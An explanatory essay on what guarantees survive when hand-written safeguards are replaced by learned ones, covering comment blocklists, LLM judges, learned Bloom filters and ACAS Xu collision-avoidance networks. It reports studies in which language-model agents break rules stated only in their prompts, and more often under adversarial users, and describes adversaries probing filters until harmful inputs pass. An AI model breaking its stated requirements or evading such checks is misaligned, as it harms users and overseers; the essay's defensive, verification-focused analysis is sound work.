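# What guarantees survive when hand-written safeguards are replaced by learned ones

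## Hand-written and learned safeguards, and how to check a replacement

A software safeguard is a check that runs before an input or action takes effect. For example, a browser compares a web address with a list of dangerous sites before it loads the page, and a payment system refuses transfers above a set limit. For decades programmers wrote nearly all such checks by hand. Many newer ones are learned, meaning that engineers train a model on examples and use it in place of the list or formula.

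A hand-written safeguard is a check that follows rules, formulas or tables that people specified and can read. A learned safeguard is a check whose behaviour comes from a model trained on examples. This includes a language model that applies a written policy, because people can read the policy but not the process the model uses to apply it. A handoff is the replacement of all or part of a hand-written safeguard with a learned one. Engineers usually have good reasons for a handoff, because lists go out of date, formulas cover only the situations their authors thought of, and a trained model often makes fewer errors on average. But a lower average error rate does not show that the specific guarantees people relied on still hold.

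### A ten-word blocklist and its copy

Suppose a discussion forum holds back every comment that contains one of ten listed insults. The program converts each comment to lower case, splits it into words and holds it if any word is on the list. To build a learned version, an engineer takes 100,000 old comments, labeled with the list's decisions, and trains a classifier, a model that gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. The new program holds any comment that scores above 0.5. On 10,000 other comments, the list and the classifier give the same answer 9,990 times. Their agreement rate, the share of inputs on which the learned safeguard gives the same output as the one it replaces, is 99.9%.

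The ten disagreements can mean different things. The classifier may let an insult through because the training comments contained it only three times. This is a miss, in which the safeguard passes something it should stop. A civil comment that discusses a heated argument may score 0.6 and cause a false alarm, in which the safeguard stops something harmless. The classifier may also hold a misspelt insult that the list would have passed. The forum's owners would call this an improvement, but the agreement rate counts it as an error because it measures how closely the classifier matches the list, including the list's faults.

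### What a rule may offer

A rule like the blocklist may offer five things: the same output whenever the input is the same, guaranteed action on listed cases, a readable reason for each decision, edits that affect only the cases they target, and a worst-case guarantee.

The list gives the same comment the same verdict every time. A small classifier on fixed hardware can usually match this, but a language model on a shared server often cannot, even at "temperature 0", the setting at which it always picks the most probable next piece of text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the cause to how servers group requests into batches. Computers round the results of addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly. The order depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how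 many other people are using the server. In the paper's experiment, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. Engineers can restore this consistency with routines that fix the order of the additions. These made all 1,000 answers identical, but slowed a separate speed test from 26 seconds to 42.

Those answers ran to 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and did not diverge until the 103rd token, so a one-word verdict should vary much less, though it does still vary. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority at the default temperature, and setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. The study used only 29 tasks, older models and deliberately close pairs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports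 less inconsistency in whether a model refuses a harmful request, a decision closer to a safeguard's. At the equivalent of temperature 0, a single run agreed with the verdict of many runs 98.7% of the time, for models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

A guarantee on listed cases matters most where a single failure does serious harm. The list always stops all ten words, but the classifier can't guarantee that it will stop any particular word, even one that appeared thousands of times in its training data. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent, a language model that can look up and cancel bookings. Its instructions forbid cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken, but the agent can do it anyway, because the rule exists only as a sentence in its prompt. In the paper's airline tests,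 52% of runs with the older GPT-4o and 20% of runs with GPT-5 broke at least one requirement that a few lines of ordinary code could have enforced.

The list can also report which word caused the block. A classifier returns a score. A language model can write an explanation, but that explanation is also model output and may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Readable reasons are useful even when the reader is a machine. Hong and colleagues put coded checks around the tools of an in-car assistant, so that each blocked call returned a message naming the requirement it violated. The share of tasks the assistant completed at the first attempt rose from 59% to 72%, which they think is likely because the agent used the message to try a permitted route.

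A local edit is a change that corrects one case and is known to leave all others as they were. If the owners strike a word from the list, only the verdicts on comments containing that word can change. Retraining the classifier on a corrected example shifts numbers that every other verdict also depends on. When a language model applies a written policy, anyone can change a sentence, and the edit has its intended effect but also changes some other verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this by giving models a record of an agent's actions and a safety policy, then rewording the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as leaving the meaning unchanged. Rewording alone changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, after subtracting the flips that occur when the same prompt is run again. Under such rewording, 18–43% of all flips, depending on the model,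 were on clear cases. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy flipped 32–71% of verdicts, almost all in the intended direction. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips from equivalent rewording, though 31% of the flips it did show were on clear cases. Better models may therefore make these unintended changes considerably less common.

Many hand-written rules lack some of these properties too. On 2 July 2019, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, changed one of the 3,868 rules in its firewall. The rule contained a text pattern that could take an enormous number of steps to evaluate (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). A simplified version needs 23 steps for a text of three characters and 555 for one of 22. Processors across the company's network ran at full load, and its service went down for 27 minutes. Engineers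 had classed the edit as minor, and it had passed tests of what the rule should block and let through. But its effects were not local, because the rules shared processors, and the pattern was not readable in any useful sense.

Long use does not make a hand-written safeguard easier to change safely. For about a decade, the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran a hand-written program that decides whether a customer's request may reach a given resource. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, reports that by then the engineers found it increasingly difficult to convince themselves that any complex change was safe to deploy.

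### Every input, typical inputs, chosen inputs

A worst-case guarantee is a property that is true for every input in a stated range. For example, the blocklist program holds every comment that contains a listed word. This guarantee involves no probability and doesn't depend on what people usually write. A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often a property fails, valid for inputs drawn like those tested. For the classifier, it might be that among comments like last month's, it misses at most 1 in 10,000 of those it should hold. The classifier could meet that bound and still miss one of the ten insults every time, provided the insult is rare enough.

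A worst-case guarantee can be much narrower than the goal behind it. The blocklist's guarantee covers only ten strings of letters, but the forum's owners want to prevent abuse. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 93 (74%) of 126 requirements for business agents, drawn from three test suites. Nearly all of those 93 needed only simple checks. The other 33 concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. For example, one forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A program can enforce a cruder version that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would frustrate many customers. A language model wrote one of the three sets of requirements, so the 74% is a rough figure.

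Learned models can also carry worst-case guarantees, usually over small ranges. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the standard form, called robustness: for all inputs *x* and *x′*, if the distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) is below some *ε*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*). That is, no sufficiently small change to the input alters the output. Tools can establish this around a given input, though it often takes several thousand runs of the model. The guarantee cannot hold everywhere for a model that ever changes its answer, because some inputs lie beside the boundary between two answers. Nor does it ensure that the shared answer is correct.

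Optimisation pressure is the search, by training or by an adversary, for inputs that the safeguard judges wrongly. A worst-case guarantee survives this pressure because it already covers any input the search can find, but a statistical guarantee does not, because the inputs are no longer drawn like those tested. In the medical-records tests of Hong and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent with the rules in its prompt broke an enforceable requirement in 23% of ordinary tasks and in 62% of tasks in which the user was trying to make it do so. The comparison is loose because the adversarial set had only 50 tasks and was built separately. With coded checks, both figures necessarily fell to zero, since the researchers used the same checks to define a violation and to block it. That zero is a worst-case guarantee about the stated requirements and does not measure harms that the requirements left out.

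### Comparing the old safeguard with the new one

The most direct method is to run both safeguards on every possible input, which works when there are few inputs. An engineer can feed the classifier each of the ten insults on its own, or every word in a dictionary, but can't test every possible comment, since 200 characters drawn from 26 letters and a space allow about 10²⁸⁶ combinations. With a finite table, like those used in aircraft collision avoidance, an engineer can compare the two safeguards at every entry, but not at every point between entries.

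Formal verification replaces the enumeration with a proof. Someone writes a specification in logic of what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it for all inputs in the range. Most learned models have no such specification, because their tasks involve concepts that no formula defines, such as an abusive comment. A handoff has a small advantage because the old rule can serve as a partial specification ("holds every comment containing a listed word").

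AWS provides the best-documented case of a checked replacement, although both its old and new engines were hand-written. Chakarov and colleagues wrote a specification of the old engine's behaviour, proved 52 statements about that specification, and then proved that the new program matched it on every input. The specification and proofs took 11,570 lines, compared with 2,751 for the program, and the project lasted four years. But the proofs covered only what the specification described. When the team ran the two engines side by side, it found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. In one, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates because it assumed nothing depended on them.

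AWS checked its new engine by running it alongside the old one on live traffic, a method often called shadow running. The old safeguard keeps making the decisions while the new one processes the same inputs, and a program records every difference. AWS began with 0.1% of requests and worked up to all of them, through eight versions of the new engine. The last version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. The team then let the new engine make the decisions and ran the old one in the shadow for another month. Similar testing is now routine for controls on AI systems. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway for language-model requests in which administrators first run each new control on real traffic without blocking anything.

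Shadow running covers only what users happen to send, and it cannot show how they would react to being blocked. It also carries risk. The Cloudflare rule exhausted the processors even though it was running in a "simulate" mode that blocked nothing. Shadow running measures how often the old and new safeguards agree. AWS wanted an identical engine, so it could treat each difference as a fault. But when a learned safeguard replaces a hand-written one, many differences may be improvements, and a person has to judge them one by one.

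Comparing outputs one at a time cannot settle whether some properties hold. "No collision" is a closed-loop property, meaning that it depends on how the whole system behaves over time, as each output changes the next input. Two controllers that agree on 99.9% of outputs may still steer into different situations.

Sampling, finally, means testing on a selection of inputs, taken from logs or a generator, and inferring the rest. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes testing with generated inputs for Cedar, another language for access rules. Its developers proved properties of a model of the system, wrote the production code separately, and fed both the same random inputs to look for disagreements. They acknowledged that compiling the proved model directly would have given them a proof of equivalence rather than a test. The usefulness of such a test depends on its inputs. At AWS, nearly all purely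 random requests would have been denied immediately and exercised little of the code, so the engineers wrote generators that produced requests that often matched the rules. Those tests exposed 13 differences early on.

### The rule of three

How much does a clean test establish? Let *p* be the unknown probability that the safeguard misses an input it should stop. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no miss in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have just a 5% chance:

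(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley with the apt title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

Supporting a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, because 3/*n* must equal 1/10,000. The exact number is 29,956. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, the Python library `reliability` gives 2,995. With a single miss, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/*n*, and supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials. Only inputs the safeguard should stop count as trials. If one comment in 500 is abusive, getting 30,000 abusive comments means collecting 15 million comments and having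 a reliable way to find the abusive ones.

Even at the largest scale, with 10¹⁵ matching requests, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 disagreements in 10¹⁵ requests. At AWS's billion requests a second, that allows up to about one disagreement every four days. A proof can rule out such rare disagreements, which no practicable amount of testing could do.

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* gives the conditions as independent events and a constant probability. Safeguard tests often violate them. Suppose the 30,000 test comments are 3,000 comments in ten rewordings each, and the rewordings pass or fail together. The test then has 3,000 trials and supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Repairing the model after each failure and rerunning the same test until it passes is worse, because a clean run was then bound to happen eventually.

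The probability of a miss depends on both the classifier and the comments it receives, so it changes when a new topic or new slang appears. *AgentTrust* (2026), a proposal for checking the actions of AI agents, notes that trained filters are known to perform worse on inputs unlike their training data and against simple evasion.

If a filter misses exactly 1 harmful input in 10,000, an adversary who submits 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance, by the same calculation, of getting at least one through. This takes no skill, and an adversary who learns from each refusal will usually need far fewer attempts.

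### Keeping both: veto and overrule

A hybrid keeps part of the hand-written safeguard alongside the learned one, and the guarantees that survive depend on which part prevails when they disagree. In the veto design, an input passes only if both parts allow it. In the overrule design, the hand-written rule screens every input, and the learned part reviews the blocked inputs and may release them.

| Rule | Learned part | Rule keeps a veto | Learned part may overrule |
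|---|---|---|---|
| blocks | blocks | blocked | blocked |
| blocks | allows | **blocked** | **allowed** |
| allows | blocks | blocked | allowed |
| allows | allows | allowed | allowed |

The second row determines whether the guarantee survives. Under a veto, everything the rule blocked before the handoff stays blocked, however badly the learned part performs and however hard someone searches for its errors, so the hybrid keeps the rule's worst-case guarantee. For example, a permission classifier for a coding agent could add refusals to a fixed list of forbidden commands but not lift any. If the learned part may overrule the rule, the guarantee is lost, and whether the ten insults stay blocked depends on the classifier's judgement. Some designs let the learned part overrule the rule in both directions, which changes the third row to "blocked" and leaves the second unchanged.

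People choose the overrule design because a veto preserves the rule's mistakes along with its guarantee. If the blocklist stops 2% of harmless comments and the classifier stops 1%, a hybrid in which the list has a veto stops between 2% and 3% of them, while one in which the classifier can overrule the list stops at most 1%. But the overrule design misses more abuse. If the list misses 40% of abusive comments and the classifier misses 10%, the veto design misses at most 10%, while the overrule design misses at least 40% because nothing re-examines the comments the list let through.

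AWS's engine uses the veto logic among its own rules. A request succeeds only if some rule allows it and no rule denies it. "Deny Trumps Allow" is one of the 52 statements that Chakarov and colleagues proved. Any such guarantee depends on coverage, the share of relevant inputs or actions that reach the safeguard. If the forum adds private messages and nobody connects them to the filter, the ten words will get through in those messages under either design.

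## Blocklists of web addresses: the learned Bloom filter

A browser that warns people about dangerous sites has to check every address they open against a list that can have millions of entries. Storing the full list takes up memory on each device, and asking a server about every address takes time. A Bloom filter is a compressed version of the list that sometimes reports a match for an unlisted address but never misses a listed one. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) says that Google Chrome once kept its list of malicious addresses in such a filter. In a learned Bloom filter, a classifier does part of the matching. The learned filter still never misses a listed address, but its rate of false alarms depends on which addresses people visit.

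### Bits and hash functions

Burton Bloom described the filter in 1970. It consists of an array of *m* bits, all 0 at first, and *k* hash functions. Each hash function turns an address into a position in the array that looks random but is always the same for that address. To add an address, a program computes its *k* positions and sets those bits to 1. With three hash functions, for example, an address might set bits 4, 19 and 72. To look up an address, the program computes its positions again. A 0 at any of them proves that nobody added the address. If all of them hold a 1, the filter reports a match.

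A listed address always produces a match, because adding it set its bits and nothing resets them. An unlisted address causes a false alarm when other addresses happen to have set all of its bits. After a program has added *n* addresses, any given bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*), or about e^(−*kn*/*m*). The probability that an unlisted address finds a 1 at all *k* positions is therefore

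*p* ≈ (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

This is smallest when *k* = (*m*/*n*) · ln 2, which leaves half the bits at 1 and gives *p* = 2^(−*k*). Solving for the memory per address gives

*m*/*n* = −ln *p* / (ln 2)²

or 9.6 bits for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 14.4 bits for 0.1%, however long the addresses are.

The randomness in this rate comes from the hash functions. Mitzenmacher (2019) points out in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* that the rate is essentially the same for any set of distinct unlisted addresses chosen independently of the hash functions. An engineer can therefore measure it on random strings and rely on the result for real traffic.

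The guarantee against misses covers only addresses on the list, and the list omits some dangerous sites. 9to5Google reported that Chrome's standard protection refreshed the list on each device every 30 to 60 minutes, while the average malicious site existed for less than 10 minutes. Google expected to block 25% more phishing attempts by checking addresses in real time against the list on its servers.

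### Handing part of the list to a classifier

*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), by Kraska, Beutel, Chi and colleagues, starts from the fact that a Bloom filter ignores what the addresses look like. The filter uses the same 9.6 bits for an obvious imitation of a bank's login page as for an address nobody would suspect. The paper's learned filter adds a classifier *f*, trained on listed and unlisted addresses, and a threshold τ. If an address scores τ or more, the learned filter reports a match. Otherwise it checks a backup, a small ordinary Bloom filter that stores only the listed addresses the classifier fails to flag.

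The researchers tested the design on 1.7 million phishing addresses from Google's transparency report. The unlisted addresses were a mix of random ones and harmless ones that resemble phishing pages. The classifier, a small neural network that processes an address character by character, took up 0.026 MB. The researchers set its threshold to flag 0.5% of the unlisted addresses in a validation set, and it flagged 0.4976% of those in a separate test set. It missed 55% of the listed addresses, which therefore went into the backup. For a total false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier and backup together needed 1.31 MB, 36% less than the 2.04 MB an ordinary filter needed. For a rate of 0.1%, they needed 2.59 MB, only 15% less than the ordinary filter's 3.06 MB, because with the stricter threshold the backup had to hold 76% of the list.

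The classifier was trained on the same list it was supposed to recognise. That is acceptable here because the list is fixed and the aim is to memorise it, though it would be a serious flaw in most tests. Only the unlisted test addresses need to be absent from the training data.

### Why there are still no misses

Every listed address *x* produces a match. If *f*(*x*) ≥ τ, the classifier flags it. If *f*(*x*) < τ, the backup checks it and finds a match, because the engineers stored *x* there when they built the filter and a Bloom filter never misses what it stores. This holds however poor the classifier is. If the classifier flagged nothing, the whole list would go into the backup, and the only waste would be the memory the classifier uses.

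The proof assumes that *f*(*x*) is the same at lookup as it was when the engineers built the backup. Suppose a blocklisted address scored just above the threshold on their server but, because of rounding, scores just below it on a phone. The classifier doesn't flag the address and the backup doesn't contain it, so it gets through. Engineers can avoid this by using integer arithmetic or by also storing addresses that score slightly above the threshold in the backup.

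Some newer designs deliberately give up the guarantee. Banoun, Menasché and Rottenstreich (2026), in *Learning Filters with Certainty*, replace the backup's bits with counters that record how many times stored items have hit each position. A match is more likely to be genuine when its counts are high, so their filters can reject matches with low counts. In a simulation with 1,000 listed items among 10,000, a match whose counters were all 1 was genuine only 34% of the time. Rejecting all such matches would remove 39% of the false alarms but miss 16% of the listed items. The researchers present their designs as a trade-off between false alarms and missed items, not as replacements for a filter that never misses.

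### False alarms and traffic

The classifier's false alarms are final, because the backup can add matches but can't withdraw any. If *F* is the share of unlisted addresses that the classifier flags, and *B* is the backup's false-alarm rate, the total rate is

*F* + (1 − *F*) · *B*

*B* is still a property of random hashing, but *F* depends on the addresses that people visit.

For example, a blocklist might hold one million addresses. The classifier flags 0.5% of unlisted addresses and misses half of the listed ones, and the backup filter has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The backup stores the 500,000 missed addresses at 11.03 bits each, or 0.69 MB. A classifier as small as the one in the phishing test brings the total to 0.72 MB. The combined false-alarm rate is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005, or 0.9975%. An ordinary Bloom filter with the same rate needs 1.20 MB, so the learned filter uses 40% less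 memory.

Now suppose that many harmless sites adopt long login addresses of a kind that the classifier scores highly, and *F* rises to 5%. Neither filter misses any listed address, but the learned filter's total false-alarm rate becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005, or 5.475%. Among a million different unlisted addresses, its expected number of false alarms rises from 9,975 to 54,750, while the ordinary filter would still cause about 9,975. A larger backup would hardly help, because even a perfect one leaves the rate at 5%.

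Mitzenmacher proves a weaker, statistical guarantee for the learned filter. If the test addresses and the later traffic come from the same distribution, the probability that their measured false-alarm rates differ by *ε* or more is at most

2e^(−*ε*²*T*/2) + 2e^(−*ε*²*Q*/2)

where *T* and *Q* are the numbers of addresses in the test and in the traffic. By this bound, 95% confidence that the two rates lie within 0.1 percentage points of each other takes about 8.8 million addresses in each set, though sharper bounds would need far fewer. The theorem gives little guidance once the traffic changes. Mitzenmacher also warns that in security settings the addresses people look up may resemble the listed ones, and the classifier makes most of its false alarms on such addresses.

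Kraska and colleagues also tried other mixtures of traffic. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the memory saving was 60% when all the unlisted addresses were random and 21% when all of them resembled phishing pages. They matched the validation data to the traffic each time, so these figures measure how an anticipated change affects memory use, but not how far an unnoticed change would raise the false-alarm rate.

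Mitzenmacher's remedy is the sandwiched filter, which puts another ordinary Bloom filter in front of the classifier. The front filter stores the whole list, and only addresses that match it go on to the classifier and the backup. If it lets through a share *A* of unlisted addresses, the total false-alarm rate is *A* · (*F* + (1 − *F*) · *B*), where *F* is the classifier's false-alarm rate and *B* is the backup's. In one calculation, the classifier flagged 1% of unlisted addresses and half of listed ones. Moving some of the backup's memory to a front filter cut the total rate from 1.0% to 0.19%, while memory excluding the classifier stayed at 10 bits per listed address.

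The front filter also limits the damage from a shift in traffic. If *A* is 20%, the total rate cannot exceed 20% even if the classifier flags everything it receives. This ceiling again comes from random hashing, so it doesn't depend on what people visit. The front filter has no misses either, so it doesn't lose any listed address.

### Changing the list or the classifier

To add an address, a program checks whether the classifier already flags it and, if not, adds it to the backup. Mitzenmacher notes that additions raise the false-alarm rate more than they would in an ordinary filter, because the backup is smaller. Suppose 100,000 addresses from a new kind of phishing campaign join the list in the worked example, and the classifier recognises none of them. The false-alarm rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.6% in the ordinary filter and to about 1.8% in the learned one.

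Removing an address is harder. In an ordinary Bloom filter, resetting its bits to 0 could make the filter miss other addresses that share them. Replacing the bits with counters solves this, but it doesn't unblock an address that the classifier flags. A cleaned-up website would then need an entry in a separate list of exceptions.

Retraining the classifier can break the guarantee against misses. Suppose an improved classifier flags 510,000 of the million listed addresses instead of 500,000, but no longer flags 20,000 that the old one did. The existing backup contains none of those 20,000. About 100 will match it by accident, and the rest will get through. So a classifier that is better on average produces a filter that misses 2% of its list. The engineers have to rebuild the backup from the full list and release it with the new classifier, so they must keep the full list.

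They can also run every listed address through the new filter before they release it. A million lookups take little time, and this check would expose all 19,900 misses, while shadow running would find only some of them. Hess's *PrefixSet as an alternate to BloomFilter for safe-browsing* describes how Chrome used shadow running for a different replacement. The browser kept following its Bloom filter while it logged differences from a new compressed list.

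Retraining does not reliably reduce false alarms. In *How to Train Your Filter*, Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026) ran ten rounds of updates, each time replacing a fifth of the stored items, retraining the classifiers and rebuilding the filters. False alarms fell sharply on a set of network records but generally rose on a set of malicious addresses. The test on addresses was harsh because the new "malicious" entries were addresses labeled harmless in the dataset, which weakens any pattern a classifier could learn.

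### Queries chosen to cause false alarms

Someone who can observe a filter's answers can collect false matches and send them again, for instance to slow down a service that double-checks every match. False matches matter more when the list holds approved items. Almashaqbeh and colleagues point out that a false match in a list of known email senders lets spam through. Such a filter never stops a listed sender, but keeping spam out depends on its weaker guarantee, the bound on false matches.

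Sabale and colleagues also tested repeated false alarms, which made up between 2% and 10% of the queries. The false-alarm rates of two learned designs rose with that share. A hand-written adaptive filter of the same size had rates up to 1,000 times lower. After each false alarm, the adaptive filter stores more bits of the entry that caused it, so the same query can't cause another. With high probability, the number of false alarms is at most a constant multiple of the number implied by the filter's nominal rate, for any sequence of queries, even one chosen by an adversary. The filter needs feedback about errors and a full copy of the list in slower storage. Lookups in the learned filters took up to 10,000 times as long as in the adaptive filter, mostly because of the classifier. But when each item came up only once, one of the learned designs had the fewest false alarms.

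Almashaqbeh and colleagues give what they believe are the first learned filters with proven bounds against an adversary who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. Their main design extends the *Partitioned Learned Bloom Filter* (2020), which uses separate backup filters for different ranges of the classifier's score. Their classifier divides the list into flagged and unflagged addresses, each with its own ordinary filter. A lookup runs the classifier on an address and then checks the filter for the group it is assigned to, so the classifier alone can never produce a match.

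Before hashing, the program scrambles each address with a secret key. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) introduced this technique and proved that compact filters can resist adversaries with realistic computing power if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography assumes that they exist. With the secret key, the probability that an address chosen by an adversary causes a false alarm is at most the higher of the two filters' false-alarm rates, plus a negligible amount. This holds even if the adversary knows the classifier or has tampered with its training data.

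The table compares the designs on the worked example. The sandwiched filter's front part lets through 20% of unlisted addresses. In the keyed design, the filter for flagged addresses has a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the other filter has a rate of 1%.

| Design | Memory | False alarms, usual traffic | False alarms after the shift | If the classifier flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 MB | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
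| Learned | 0.72 MB | 1.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Sandwiched | 1.13 MB | 0.2% | 1.1% | 20% |
| Two keyed filters | 0.92 MB | 1.0% | 1.5% | 10% |

The keyed design saves memory by allowing one filter a higher false-alarm rate, and an adversary can target that filter. Almashaqbeh and colleagues calculated that, with 2 MB for 1.7 million addresses, their design causes fewer false alarms than a keyed ordinary filter as long as adversarial queries make up less than half of the traffic. That threshold depends on the accuracy they assumed for the classifier. The key must also stay secret, which is feasible on a server but much harder in a browser, where the filter and its key are stored on the user's machine.

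The second design, Cuckoo-LBF, stores short keyed fingerprints in tables and resists an adversary who guesses only when the odds look good. Its test program skips any listed address that it cannot place after 5,000 attempts at rearranging a table. The filter can then miss that address, so in this program the guarantee against misses depends on the tables having enough room.

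## Aircraft collision avoidance: from tables to neural networks

Large airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Engineers began designing the current system in the late 1970s. The US Federal Aviation Administration has led work on its successor, a family of systems called ACAS X, which look up their instructions in large numeric tables. The table of turn instructions for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, takes up gigabytes, more than certified flight computers can easily hold. In 2016, researchers proposed replacing it with a neural network about a thousandth of the size.

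A learned Bloom filter keeps its guarantee because a backup can correct each lookup separately. Collision avoidance aims to keep aircraft from colliding, which is a closed-loop property that depends on more than individual outputs. Most attempts to prove properties of the networks' individual outputs succeeded, but a search through whole encounters found cases in which the networks steer an aircraft into danger. The table they replaced may have had similar faults.

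### Seven inputs and five advisories

Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses an advisory for the aircraft that carries it (the "own aircraft") in response to another aircraft (the "intruder"). It uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Of the five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" leaves the own aircraft free to continue, "weak left" and "weak right" mean a turn of 1.5 degrees a second, and "strong left" and "strong right" mean 3 degrees a second. The system should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after losing vertical separation.

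Nobody typed in the table's entries. Engineers described encounters as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities, and a program worked out the best action in every state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out the calculation for two simplified systems of this kind. Every state *s* and action *a* has a score *Q*(*s*, *a*), which starts at zero. The program then repeats the update

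*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* · Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

where the sum runs over all next states *s′* and the maximum over all next actions *a′*. *R* is the immediate reward, with a penalty for a near-collision and others for alerts and for reversing an earlier advisory. *T* is the probability of reaching *s′*, and *γ* gives later rewards less weight. In flight, the system looks up the current state and picks the action with the best score.

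The table counts as a hand-written safeguard because people specified the model and the penalties, and anyone can look up an entry, although an entry is only five numbers with no explanation. The method weighs the risk of a near-collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, so the table never came with a worst-case guarantee against near-collisions. Its firm guarantee was only that engineers could list its advisory for every state on the grid.

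### From gigabytes to megabytes

The full calculation for ACAS Xu produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Engineers thinned the table by a factor of 180 by removing states where the scores varied smoothly. The remaining 120 million states still took up more than 2 GB. When a situation falls between entries, the system uses the nearest entry. The table that the networks had to copy was therefore already an approximation.

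*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes a single network of about 600,000 parameters, or 2.4 MB, trained to reproduce the scores. When it was trained to minimise ordinary squared error, it reproduced the table's turn advisories in only 72–74% of the states that had them. The best two scores are often close together, so a small error can swap them. Increasing the penalty for errors that could change the best advisory raised the figure to 90–94%. Across all states, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07%, or about 2.5 million states. Overall agreement is higher than agreement on turns because "clear of conflict" is easier to reproduce and fills much of the table.

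They also tried a method without learning, which "folds" the table along its symmetries and merges nearly identical parts. They tested every version in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, weighting each encounter by how likely it was.

| | Original table | Folded table (most faithful version) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | over 2 GB | 813 MB | 2.4 MB |
| States with a different best advisory | – | 0.34% | 2.07% |
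| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.546 | 1.545 | 1.272 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 0.74% | 0.74% | 0.69% |

In simulation, the network had 18% fewer near-collisions than the table it was copying. Julian and colleagues think this may be because the network's output changes smoothly between grid points, while the table jumps from one entry to the next. In one encounter, the network advised a left turn slightly earlier than the table did, and the aircraft passed safely in front of the intruder. With the table, the aircraft turned too late, reversed its turn and had a near-collision. The network also issued fewer alerts, but the researchers cautioned that this might not hold in ordinary traffic because the simulated encounters were mostly near misses.

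However, the network was slow, taking 0.32 milliseconds per evaluation, about 100 times as long as a table lookup, though optimised code cut this to 0.077 milliseconds. The developers later replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that each network takes the other five inputs and has six layers of 50 units, with 13,305 parameters in total. Together, the 45 networks have about as many parameters as the single large one, but the system only has to run one at a time.

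Sources disagree about how much memory this saved. Katz and colleagues report a reduction from over 2 GB to under 3 MB, and Pagetti (2023), in a talk at the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, reported one from 4 GB to 3 MB. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) also starts from 4 GB but puts the same networks at 150 MB. The parameter count supports the figure of about 3 MB, since 598,725 parameters of four bytes each take up 2.4 MB.

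The simulation results in the table belong to the single large network. Most later verification work concerns the 45 small ones.

### Proofs about single outputs

Because a simulation can test only a finite number of the infinitely many inputs a network accepts, Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to prove that a property holds for every input in a range. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and if the search ends without finding one, the property holds for the whole range. Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Once we know which units pass on zero, the whole network is a linear formula that standard methods can solve, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex therefore starts with the units undecided and splits a unit into two cases only after repeated attempts to repair its value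 have failed.

Of the ten properties the researchers wrote, seven held on every network for which the search finished. For example, none of the 42 networks tested ever gives "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. Another property, about distant and much slower intruders, held on 41 networks after 110 hours of computing, but the program ran out of time on the other four. The program gave no answer for one property, which was tested on a single network.

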